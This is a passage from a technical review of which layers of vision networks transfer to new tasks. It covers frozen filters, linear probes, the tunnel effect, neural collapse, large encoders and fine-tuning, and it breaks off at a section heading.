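They found the eight as follows.

1. They collected the 7×7 depthwise filters of publicly available trained networks and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed each filter to a single number between 0 and 1.
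2. They took 50 evenly spaced numbers and turned each back into a filter, which gave 50 candidates.
3. In a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, they replaced every filter with its closest approximation of the form a·f + b, where f is a candidate, a rescales it and b shifts all its weights by the same amount.
4. They removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal cost the least accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left.
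5. They added four close variants of each of the ten best candidates and repeated the removal. This time they stopped at eight, just before accuracy dropped steeply.

Replacing all 49,632 depthwise filters in the largest ConvNeXt V2 with these eight patterns, without retraining, lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 86.3% to 82.8%. Using eight random filters instead gave about 0.1%, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes.

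The next experiment trained networks from the start with the eight patterns frozen in every layer, so that only the shift b could change within each filter. Four sizes of ConvNeXt V2 scored between 80.2% and 85.4% on ImageNet, each slightly higher than the same network with ordinary trainable filters and no additional pretraining. HorNet Tiny scored half a point lower with the frozen patterns. On the breeds dataset, ConvNeXt Femto scored 66.4% with the eight frozen patterns, 56.0% with filters copied from ImageNet and 36.3% with filters it learned itself.

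Lindeberg and colleagues asked what the eight patterns are mathematically. Their model starts from a Gaussian blur,

G(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) / 2πσ²

where x and y are the distances from the centre of the filter and σ sets the width of the blur. One of the eight filters is simply this blur. Another sharpens the image. The other six subtract blurred values at nearby pixels, either horizontally or vertically, and so respond to edges. The blur is slight, with σ between roughly half a pixel and one pixel in the best version of the model.

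With these idealised filters frozen in every layer, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny averaged 82.5% accuracy over three runs, compared with 82.8% for the original. This was an easier test than training from scratch, because the other weights started from a pretrained network and each channel received the type of filter that a fully trained network had used in that position. Of the 6,624 channels, 4,176 received the plain blur.

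Starting from general assumptions about how vision should behave when an image shifts or changes scale, theorists had already derived Gaussian filters of this kind for the first stage of a visual system. The new finding is that the same simple shapes are also enough in the last layers.

A blur or an edge filter contains no information about leopards or street signs. If a network with eight fixed patterns can tell 1,000 classes apart, nearly everything it has learned about those classes must be in its pointwise layers and other trainable weights. Evidence that the spatial filters are general therefore doesn't establish that whole layers are general.

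### Random filters as a control

Even the success of the copied filters might have little to do with what they had learned. Testing this would require freezing random filters and training the other weights around them. The follow-up did not do this with its eight random filters, because the rest of the network was not trained to adjust to them.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, trained standard networks with all spatial filters frozen at their random starting values. On ImageNet, most of the networks lost between 3.2 and 8.2 percentage points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.3. It lost more because it is the only one of these networks that doesn't follow its spatial convolutions with pointwise ones.

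Their explanation takes one line of algebra. If several filters Kⱼ read the same input X and a pointwise step mixes their outputs, then

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (Kⱼ ∗ X) = (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Kⱼ) ∗ X

so learning the mixture amounts to learning a new filter. A 3×3 filter consists of nine numbers, and nine random filters are almost always enough to build any other. In real networks, normalisation and nonlinear steps between the two operations make this only approximately true.

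The algebra does not apply directly to ConvNeXt. As Lindeberg and colleagues point out, depthwise filters act on different channels, so the pointwise step combines their outputs, not the filters. But an earlier pointwise layer could send nearly the same signal to several channels, which would have an effect similar to combining the filters.

Random depthwise filters also work well. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, tested ConvMixer, a network made of depthwise and pointwise convolutions. With random, frozen depthwise filters and learned channel mixing, its accuracy on ImageNet was only slightly below that of the fully trained version at every depth they tried. When they trained only the depthwise filters, accuracy was far lower. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that ConvMixer also does about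 as well with frozen impulse filters, which have a single non-zero weight and only shift a channel's map by a few pixels.

If random filters can nearly match learned ones, the successful transfer of learned filters is weak evidence that a network reuses anything task-related. The missing experiment is to train two ConvNeXts on the natural classes, one with frozen random filters and the other with frozen filters copied from a network trained on the man-made classes. Gavrikov and Keuper found that learning the filters matters more for larger filters, so random 7×7 filters might do noticeably worse than copied ones.

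Some evidence suggests that the eight patterns work better than arbitrary ones. Cazenavette and colleagues also gave every channel of a ResNet the same set of nine random filters, and accuracy dropped sharply. Babaiee and colleagues gave every layer the same eight patterns and lost almost no accuracy. The comparison is loose because the designs and filter sizes differ, but it suggests that a small set has to be well chosen, whereas a large random set happens to cover what is needed.

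*CNN Filter DB* (2022) describes a collection of more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from hundreds of networks trained on many tasks. The filters were fairly similar across most groupings, but the most specialised ones were in the last layers. These filters may not be tuned to particular classes, because Gavrikov and Keuper found that the last-layer filters of an ordinary ResNet had collapsed into a few repeated patterns.

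### Complete layers in ResNets

Babaiee and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to the original, because they froze complete layers. To find out whether ConvNeXt's result was due to its split convolutions or to better training methods, they used modern methods to train ResNet-50, which has no depthwise convolutions. A ResNet is built from blocks, and a residual connection adds each block's input to its output.

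ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy on the natural classes when all 49 convolutional layers were copied from the man-made task and frozen. AlexNet lost about 25 percentage points on the same pair of tasks, and it kept only 87% of its accuracy even when transferring between random halves of ImageNet. ResNet-50's late features are therefore much more reusable than AlexNet's.

However, they are not completely general. A network that starts at 80% accuracy and keeps 92.5% of it would drop to 74%, misclassifying 26% of the images instead of 20%.

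Babaiee and colleagues describe selffer networks for their tests across datasets but none for the ResNets. Without them, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss in the middle of the network comes from unsuitable features and how much from the difficulty of retraining the upper layers. At the final point, only a linear classifier remains to be trained, so most of the 7.5% loss there probably occurs because the features are specific to the original task.

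ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less of their accuracy, coming close to AlexNet's level, while the larger ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all did far better. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that residual connections cannot be the main reason for good transfer, because the small ResNets have them too. They also argue that if specialisation were inherent in convolutional networks, deeper and more accurate ones should show more of it, but they show less.

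The first conclusion is reasonable, although residual connections might help in combination with something else. The second is harder to accept, because the 2014 claim is about early and late layers within one network. It doesn't imply that a network with more layers has more specialised late layers. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are two more examples of networks whose late features transfer poorly.

The two groups also differ in more than depth. The three larger networks use a different type of block, with pointwise convolutions, and pass 2,048 channels to the classifier, whereas the two smaller ones pass 512. A classifier with four times as many inputs has more features to combine, even if each is just as specialised. Widening ResNet-18 without making it deeper would help to separate the effects of width and depth.

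### Freezing from the output end

Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the 2014 procedure. In a ResNet-18, they froze layers copied from a network trained on the other task, starting at the output end, and trained the earlier layers. They argue that interpreting these results as Yosinski and colleagues interpreted theirs would imply that late layers are general and early layers specialised. They consider this absurd, so they see a flaw in the method.

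The objection applies to a careless reading of the transfer curve, which attributes each drop in accuracy to the most recently frozen layer. Freezing more layers leaves fewer to adapt, so accuracy can fall whichever end of the network the freezing starts from, even if the last layer frozen is no different from the others. Each point on the curve reflects the combined effect of all the frozen layers, plus the accuracy lost by cutting the network at that point.

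But freezing late layers does not preserve their features. When layers 1 to n are frozen, each of them computes the same function of the pixels as it did on the old task. When only the late layers are frozen, their input changes as the early layers learn. A unit that responded to wheels might come to respond to ears, because the early layers now produce the signals for ears that they used to produce for wheels. Good accuracy then shows only that the frozen weights can still be part of a useful computation, not that the old features suit the new task.

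The reversed runs also lack a selffer control. It would be simple to add one by copying the late layers from a network trained on the natural classes, freezing them and retraining the early layers on the same classes. If accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the difficulty of training early layers beneath frozen ones.

Yosinski and colleagues used selffer networks as such a control for the random halves of ImageNet, and they based their conclusion about layers 6 and 7 on the gap between transfer and selffer networks, not on the downward slope. The reversed experiment doesn't cast doubt on that gap. It is a stronger objection to the man-made/natural curve, for which they plotted no selffer networks.

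### A more distant domain

ImageNet's images of man-made and natural objects are all photographs. Huang, Pan and Lei (2019) repeated the layer-freezing procedure with two kinds of image that differ much more, transferring from photographs to radar images, in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from reflected radio waves, so the images have no colour and their textures differ from those of photographs.

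The target task was to tell three types of ship apart, with 300 training images and 346 test images. Huang and colleagues used the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, trained on one of several source tasks, and froze the first one to five. Trained from scratch on the ships, the network reached 84.4%. Two of the sources gave these results:

| Layers frozen | From ImageNet photographs | From radar images of land |
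|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 85.3% |

Huang and colleagues count a layer as general if the transfer network beats the one trained from scratch. Four layers learned from photographs meet this standard for radar. However, the standard is low with only 300 training images, for the same reason as in the experiment on cat and dog breeds. The test set is also small, and the margin at layer 3 is only one image.

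Comparing the two sources is more useful because both networks have the same design, cut and target images, so the difficulty of retraining the upper layers should be similar. The network trained on photographs scored 0.7 points lower than the one trained on radar images at layer 1, about 3 to 4 points lower at layers 2 to 4, and 7.5 points lower at layer 5. Specificity to photographs thus seems to grow with depth, as in the 2014 results, and it begins by the second layer, which had transferred almost perfectly between halves of ImageNet. Huang and colleagues also froze layers of a network trained on the target ship images and found only tiny changes in accuracy, so the cut by itself did little harm.

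Features learned from the same kind of sensor can still be a poor fit if the original task was very different. In a different network, Huang and colleagues tried features learned by reconstructing unlabelled radar images. These did worse than training from scratch at the second layer and reached only 68.0% at the fifth, compared with 83.2% for features learned by classifying military vehicles in radar images.

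These results also parallel those from the ResNets. A small network with 0.4 million weights, trained on the military vehicles, did worse on ships with frozen layers than without them at every depth. The AlexNet layers, with about 4 million weights and the same source task, did better at every depth. Larger networks may keep more features than their own task requires, which would make their late layers more useful for other tasks.

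### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and pass them through a series of blocks. In each block, a step called attention moves information between patches, and a small fully connected network then mixes the channels within each patch. These two steps have roles similar to those of depthwise and pointwise convolution, respectively.

*IRIS* (2026) describes an experiment that froze the first blocks of newer networks and adapted the later ones to new tasks with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the existing weights. For DINOv3, a family of pretrained vision transformers, results over a pool of tasks were best when adaptation began a quarter of the way through the network. For another model, AIMv2-L, the best starting point was only about a tenth of the way through. If deep blocks were as general as early ones, adapting so many of them would help little.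 Unlike in the 2014 experiment, the later blocks start from their trained weights instead of learning from scratch.

*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a 12-block vision transformer trained to find gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them), first in simulated images and then in real ones from the Euclid telescope. A similarity score between each block's activations before and after retraining showed the largest changes in blocks 10 to 12. Blocks 3 to 9 were fairly stable, but blocks 1 and 2 shifted substantially. The astronomers took the result as a sign that early blocks hold general low-level features, and they froze blocks 1 to 8. The shift in the first two blocks does not fit that account well. Real telescope images may differ from simulated ones in noise and fine texture, which would affect the first blocks first.

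Attention patterns seem less interchangeable than depthwise filters. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 20 sets of pretrained weights from 11 families of models. In each test, a new network learned ImageNet while following only the attention patterns of a pretrained one. With some of the pretrained models, the new network ended up less accurate than a network trained without this guidance. One likely reason is that a depthwise filter applies the same pattern to every image, whereas attention depends on what the image contains. Copying attention patterns therefore also copies part of the old network's features, including whatever is specific about them.

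## Which layers transfer best when read out or retrained

The results of the freezing experiments depend on both how useful a layer's features are and how well new upper layers can learn to work with them. Two other designs avoid rebuilding the upper network. Researchers either read out a single layer with a simple classifier, or start from a complete trained network and retrain, reset or swap only some of its layers.

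### Reading out a layer with a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations of one layer. To probe layer 5, a researcher runs each training image through the network, records the activations at layer 5, usually averages each channel over all positions in the image, and then fits one set of weights per class:

score for class k = wₖ · h₅(x) + bₖ

Here h₅(x) is the list of averaged activations for image x, and only wₖ and bₖ change during training. The layer's score is the probe's accuracy on new images, and probing every layer gives a curve of scores by depth. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and this avoids the retraining difficulty that lowered the scores of AlexNet's middle layers. Yosinski and colleagues' A7B network was in effect a probe of the last hidden layer.

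*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alain and Bengio introduced probes as a diagnostic tool and found that probe accuracy on the network's own task increases with depth. This is expected, even though each layer computes its output from the layers below and so can only rearrange information about the image, not add to it. The network's output layer is a linear classifier, like the probe, so training pushes the last hidden layer towards an arrangement that a linear classifier can use.

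Each layer can both help and hurt accuracy on a new task. Rearranging the features helps as long as both tasks depend on similar distinctions, but the layer can also discard detail that the original labels do not require and the new task may need. If losing that detail hurts more than the rearranging helps, accuracy on the new task peaks partway through the network and then falls, even though accuracy on the original task is still rising.

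A first-layer probe does badly on every task, including the network's own, because the average strength of edges in an image barely predicts its class. A low score in an early layer is therefore not evidence that the layer is specific. The fall after the curve's peak is informative, but even there, a lower score shows only that a linear classifier can no longer use the information. A more complex classifier might still recover it.

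### The tunnel effect

In networks trained on small images, the peak can come early. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets and probed every layer. On CIFAR-10, the 19-layer VGG-19 reached 95% of its final accuracy by layer 7, a 34-layer ResNet by layer 20, and a 13-layer fully connected network by layer 4. The paper calls the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

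They also trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes, using networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped in the tunnel, and in most experiments the best layer for the new classes was the last one before the tunnel.

To see what the tunnel does, they counted the directions in which a layer's activations vary, ignoring any with less than a thousandth of the largest variance. In VGG-19 and the fully connected network, this number fell across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. The ResNet kept more directions. In VGG-19, the drop happened within the first 75 training steps, long before the network was accurate.

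A network trained with tunnel layers depended on them, even though the task did not require them. The tunnel's weights changed much less during training than the extractor's, but resetting them to their starting values badly damaged the network. Shorter VGG networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, as long as they were at least as deep as its extractor.

### Why late layers lose detail

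The compression resembles neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to one point in the last hidden layer. As *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes, the output layer's weights for each class also line up with the mean of that class. The usual training loss shows why this could happen. Let h be the last hidden layer's activations for one image and zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ the score for class k. If c is the correct class, the loss is

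L = −z_c + log Σₖ e^(zₖ)

and its gradient with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_c

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k. Training moves h in the opposite direction, towards w_c and away from the weights of the other classes. For two photographs of cars, this pull is towards the same vector. Nothing in the formula depends on whether one car is red and the other blue, except through the class scores. Keeping the colour of a car in the last hidden layer therefore does not lower the loss unless colour helps to tell cars from other classes.

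The gradient explains the pull towards a common direction, but the full collapse also depends on other parts of training, such as penalties on large weights. This explanation applies directly only to the last hidden layer, but Masarczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern throughout the tunnel in VGG-19, with images of the same class moving closer together from layer to layer and the centres of different classes moving apart. The tunnel looks like a gradual version of neural collapse that begins well before the last layer.

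If this mechanism causes the loss of transfer, making the classes collapse more should make the features less useful elsewhere. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, supplied such a test. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks per loss, and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer for eight other datasets. They measured how tightly images cluster by class as

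R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

with distances based on the angle between activation vectors. R² is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if each class has collapsed to a single direction. Five of the losses gave these results:

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Food | Car models | Cat and dog breeds |
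|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

The usual loss had the lowest ImageNet accuracy but generally the most transferable features. Across all nine losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. Because the losses differ in many ways, the correlation could have another cause, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but increased class separation (R²) from 0.562 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy on car models from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is good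 evidence that stronger class separation, rather than a difference in how well the networks fit ImageNet, makes the last hidden layer less transferable.

The breeds dataset was an exception, as slightly higher separation helped a little. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so a network that clusters these 25 tightly can already tell most of the breeds apart. Kornblith and colleagues describe the strongly clustered features as overfitted to the original classes rather than to the original images.

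Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with different losses using CKA, a similarity score based on which images each layer treats as alike. They found consistent differences between losses only in the last third of the network, from about the 13th block on. These late layers are usually the ones that fine-tuning changes most, and when all layers were fine-tuned on the new datasets, the differences in transfer almost disappeared. In classifying car models, networks pretrained with the usual loss and with cosine softmax both reached 91.3% accuracy after fine-tuning, although their accuracy with frozen features had differed by more than 23 points.

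### Spare depth and varied training data

A network with more layers than its task requires has more room to compress its representations. Masarczyk and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, and the tunnel began at the fourth layer in each, so extra layers only made it longer. Widening the layers had less consistent effects. More classes in the training data shortened the tunnel, but more images did not seem to. VGG-19's tunnel began at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes but several times as many images.

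All of this came from images of 32×32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how far it extends. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes for the original task and for other datasets. They objected to defining the tunnel by accuracy on the original task. In one 17-layer VGG-type network, that definition placed its start at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had been falling since layer 9. They measured instead how much of its best transfer accuracy a network keeps to the end:

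r = 100 × (accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (accuracy at the best layer)

An r of 100% means that there is no tunnel. Based on each network's average r, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel (below 80%), 13 had a medium one, 8 had a weak one and 4 had practically none (95% or more).

Harun and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed mainly in one respect. VGG-type networks with 11 layers kept 89.2% of their best transfer accuracy on average, and those with 17 layers kept 69.4%. Randomly cropping and mirroring the training images (augmentation) raised the average share kept from 64.3% to 78.4%. In networks trained on 32×32 images, leaving out two early steps that shrink the image raised it from 64.9% to 84.4%. In the network whose transfer accuracy had fallen from layer 9 on, training on 224×224 images instead delayed the fall until layer 13.

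The number of classes mattered most. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, a network trained on 100 classes had a much weaker tunnel than one trained on 10. Adding more images per class made relatively little difference when the number of classes was fixed at 100. This fits the collapse explanation.

Harun and colleagues also probed eight popular networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. They revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the whole network. The strong tunnels in the 2023 experiments seem to be largely a product of small images, few classes and deep networks.

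In the repeated freezing experiments, Babaiee and colleagues found that deeper ResNets transferred better, and took this as evidence against specialisation. In Harun and colleagues' comparison, deeper VGG-type networks transferred worse. The ResNets had trained on about 500 varied classes of full-size photographs, so even the deeper ones may have had few more layers than they needed, which would help explain the difference.

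### The training objective of large encoders

Since about 2020, many vision systems have used large encoders, networks that turn an image into features for other programs to use. Most of these encoders learn from something other than class labels, and the layer that transfers best depends strongly on what the encoder learned to do.

The clearest results come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its largest encoder is a vision transformer with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. It was trained contrastively on 5.4 billion captioned images, which means it learned to give each image an output close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Bolya and colleagues then tested each layer's frozen features on a range of tasks. Some tasks need a more elaborate output network than a linear probe, and tracking needs no training at all. The table gives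 the best layer's result, with the layer's position in brackets, then the last layer's result. Depth estimation is measured by error, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Learned from | Tracking objects | Outlining objects | Estimating depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2-3B | Producing captions | 54.7 (13 of 24), 29.3 | 41.6 (20 of 24), 31.9 | 0.311 (16 of 24), 0.326 |
| DINOv2-g | Images alone | 58.5 (40 of 40), 58.5 | 48.7 (37 of 40), 48.4 | 0.279 (27 of 40), 0.290 |
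| Perception Encoder | Matching captions | 56.8 (32 of 50), 42.8 | 41.5 (44 of 50), 38.6 | 0.249 (39 of 50), 0.309 |

DINOv2's objective includes learning local detail, and its last layer is best or nearly best for tracking and outlining. On the same tasks, the two encoders trained with captions perform much worse towards their last layers. The order is reversed for questions about images, where AIMv2 does well, while DINOv2's performance on questions that involve reading text peaks in the middle of the network and then drops sharply.

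Bolya and colleagues investigated why tracking accuracy peaks early. Up to layer 32 of their encoder, each image patch exchanges information mostly with its neighbours. From layer 33 on, every patch draws on a few background patches that store information about the whole image. This helps match images to captions, which describe the whole image. But tracking relies on comparing individual patches, and its accuracy peaks at layer 32, just before the change. Bolya and colleagues describe the later layers as a decoder, which turns general features into the output needed for the training objective. The effect on other tasks is similar to that of collapse onto classes, although there are no classes here.

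In a smaller version of the encoder, a series of changes to the training method raised the best layer's object detection score by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score stopped improving after the first few changes. Testing only the output would have suggested that the encoder had learned little more about where objects are.

The most convincing evidence that the training objective determines which layer transfers best comes from continued training. Bolya and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model and trained both together to produce text about images, documents and videos. Afterwards, the last layer was best in every category of language task they tested, including locating an object from a description, which the additional training data did not cover. In a second experiment, they trained the encoder's last layer to reproduce its own earlier layer 41 and the outlines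 of objects found by another network. The best layer for tracking moved from 32 to 50, and the score rose from 56.8 to 61.5. The best layer for depth estimation moved from 39 to 46, but the error rose slightly, from 0.249 to 0.262.

### Distance from the training data

Researchers have disagreed about whether vision transformers trained in other ways also have their best features before the last layer. In 2025, Skean and colleagues reported that intermediate layers were better only in encoders trained autoregressively (by predicting an image piece by piece). Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, pointed out that these tests had used ImageNet, which was part of the encoders' training data. They probed an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, on 11 other datasets. On flowers, accuracy stayed high in the later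 layers. On images with added noise, the last layers were clearly worse than the middle ones. When they first fine-tuned the network on each dataset, the last layer was again the best.

In their smaller study, Odonnat and colleagues had no independent measure of how far each dataset was from the training data, and ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning. A dataset could therefore count as distant only because it was hard. Their larger study, from November 2026, partly solves this problem. It trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision encoders and 18 datasets. In one test, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with increasing amounts of noise, blur or other damage, so that only the distance grew while the classes stayed the same. As the damage increased, the best layer came earlier in the network, and its advantage over the last layer's output,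 the usual choice, grew.

Choosing the best place in the network tended to help more on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87 across the 18 datasets). With DINOv2, for example, the gain was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 points on quick hand-drawn sketches. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a probe with 99% accuracy cannot gain more than one point. The gains are also somewhat too high, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best place by test accuracy.

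The gain was smaller for encoders trained on more data. Among encoders with 307 million parameters, it averaged 4.4 points for a vision transformer trained on labels, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. Harun and colleagues had found a similar effect of varied data in much smaller networks. When an encoder is trained on more kinds of image, a new image is less likely to be far from its training data. But the encoders also differ in design and objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

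How well features transfer depends on where in a layer they are read as well as on the layer's depth. Each transformer layer consists of several steps, and researchers usually probe the output of the whole layer. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points within each layer. The best point was most often in the last layer, in the middle of the small fully connected network that processes each patch. Always probing there recovered 42% of the possible gain, compared with 32% for choosing the best layer and probing its output. Some of what looks like specialisation with depth may therefore come from the final step of the layer, which compresses the features. The point inside the layer also has more channels than the output, about four times as many in a standard design, and this alone gives a linear probe more features to use.

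Intermediate layers also keep information that the last one has lost or made hard to read. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) examined the images that a probe on the last of DINOv2's 12 layers got wrong. Between 18% and 76% of these images, depending on the dataset, were classified correctly by at least one of the probes on the 11 earlier layers. These figures overstate the accuracy that could be gained in practice, because with 11 attempts some answers will be right by luck, and nobody would know in advance which probe to trust.

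### Fine-tuning and the layers that keep their features

Probes leave the network unchanged, but researchers can also retrain it to see which pretrained layers remain useful. Early layers change little even without pretraining, so this comparison needs a control network trained from random weights.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and lung and heart conditions in chest X-rays, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. ImageNet weights helped very little. On the retinal images, they raised ResNet-50's score from 96.4% to 96.7%, where the score is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. Much smaller networks scored about 96% with either starting point. With only 5,000 training images, ResNet-50 gained more, from 92.2% to 94.6%,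 but a smaller network reached 93.6% without pretraining.

Raghu and colleagues then measured how similar each layer was before and after training. The lowest layers changed least, whether the network started from ImageNet weights or random ones. Only the bottom two layers, or the bottom two stages of ResNet-50, stayed clearly closer to their starting point with ImageNet weights than with random weights. By this measure, ImageNet features survive training on medical scans only near the input. The higher features may still have been useful, since training might replace a usable feature with a slightly better one.

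Raghu and colleagues found that networks trained considerably faster when they started from random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones. So part of the benefit of pretraining came from the size of the weights rather than from the features, as in Yu and Guth's experiments.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from reusing features. The experiment cut each target image into square blocks and shuffled them, with block sizes ranging down to single pixels. Shuffling pixels leaves the overall distribution of brightness and colour unchanged, but a network can no longer use a feature such as a wheel detector. For photographs and clip art, the advantage of starting from ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, which shows that much of it had come from reusing features. For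 quick sketches, the advantage did not shrink in this way. The pretrained networks learned faster in all cases, even on shuffled pixels.

To find where reuse happens, Neyshabur and colleagues built on a method from Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*. The basic test returns one part of a trained network to its starting weights, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much performance drops. In a fine-tuned network, the starting weights are the pretrained ones, so the test shows how much the new task depends on changes in that part. Neyshabur and colleagues used a refined version that also tests how sensitive the network is to small disturbances at points between the starting and final weights. The higher layers were more sensitive, and Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the network reuses features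 mostly in the layers close to the input.

After fine-tuning on chest X-rays, ResNet-50's first layer had a CKA similarity score of 0.62 with its pretrained version, and the scores for the four stages above it fell steadily from 0.46 to 0.05. The absolute values are hard to interpret because two networks trained from random weights scored below 0.01 with each other in most layers, far lower than in other studies. The decline with depth is more credible, since Raghu and colleagues found similar changes using a different similarity score.

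### Learning a second task

A network that learns a second task usually becomes much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Masarczyk and colleagues found that all the forgetting was in the early layers (the extractor, E), while the later layers (the tunnel, T) worked equally well for both tasks. If late layers were specific to a task, the forgetting should have happened mainly there. They trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saved both parts after each task, and tested combinations of them on the first task. The original combination, E₁ + T₁, scored 92.0%. With the tunnel from the second task, E₁ + T₂ scored 92.5%, but with both parts from the second task, accuracy fell to 50.8%.

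This seems to reverse the usual view, and Masarczyk and colleagues note that it conflicts with earlier results by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Harun and colleagues repeated the exchange with a ResNet-18 and two tasks of 50 ImageNet classes each, and found that swapping the tunnel greatly reduced accuracy. With full-size images, E₁ + T₁ scored 74.4% on the first task and E₁ + T₂ scored 54.3%. On the second task, replacing T₂ with T₁ lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 46.1%. Harun and colleagues concluded that the late layers learn things specific to the task, in agreement with Ramasesh and colleagues.

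The number of classes probably explains the difference. Once an extractor has separated five classes, the tunnel only has to pull five groups further apart, and one tunnel can do this about as well as another. Masarczyk and colleagues' results support this, since a tunnel from a task with few classes did poorly on a task with more. With 50 classes, the layers that Harun and colleagues exchanged still had to help separate the classes. The second network had also started from the first one's weights, and VGG-19's tunnel changes little in training, so T₁ and T₂ may already have been nearly the same.

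A tunnel can be interchangeable and still harm transfer. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained a new classifier for the first task, it reached 74.4% accuracy on the second extractor alone but only 56.1% with a tunnel in between. In Harun and colleagues' networks, by contrast, including the first task's tunnel improved recovery, from 52.5% to 57.2% with full-size images.

Forgetting also depends on the distance between the tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues found that it is worst when two tasks are moderately similar. Very similar tasks can share features, and very different ones may interfere less because they rely on different features.

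### When the first layers need retraining

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to retrain depend on how the new data differ from the original data. They retrained one group of layers at a time on seven datasets covering three types of change. Retraining the right group worked as well as or better than common methods of fine-tuning. For corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, the best group was the first few layers. This differs from the usual advice to keep the early layers and retrain the last few, which assumes that any mismatch with a new task is near the output.

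Noise in an image alters the output of the edge detectors, so every later layer receives unfamiliar input. Retraining the first layers can restore the signals that the later layers were trained to use. The late layers need not change, because a noisy photograph of a dog still has the label "dog". With a small dataset, leaving them alone also avoids overwriting useful features. Lee and colleagues proved that, for an idealised two-layer network, retraining only the first layer can beat retraining both.

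This is compatible with the probe results on noisy images, although those showed the late layers to be worst affected. A probe measures how much damage has accumulated by a given layer, while retraining shows where a repair is most effective. An error that begins in layer 1 can do most of its visible damage in layer 12. Early layers can therefore be general across sets of classes and still be specific to a kind of image. The radar experiment and the shift in the first blocks of the telescope network were earlier hints of this.

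### Where the best layer lies

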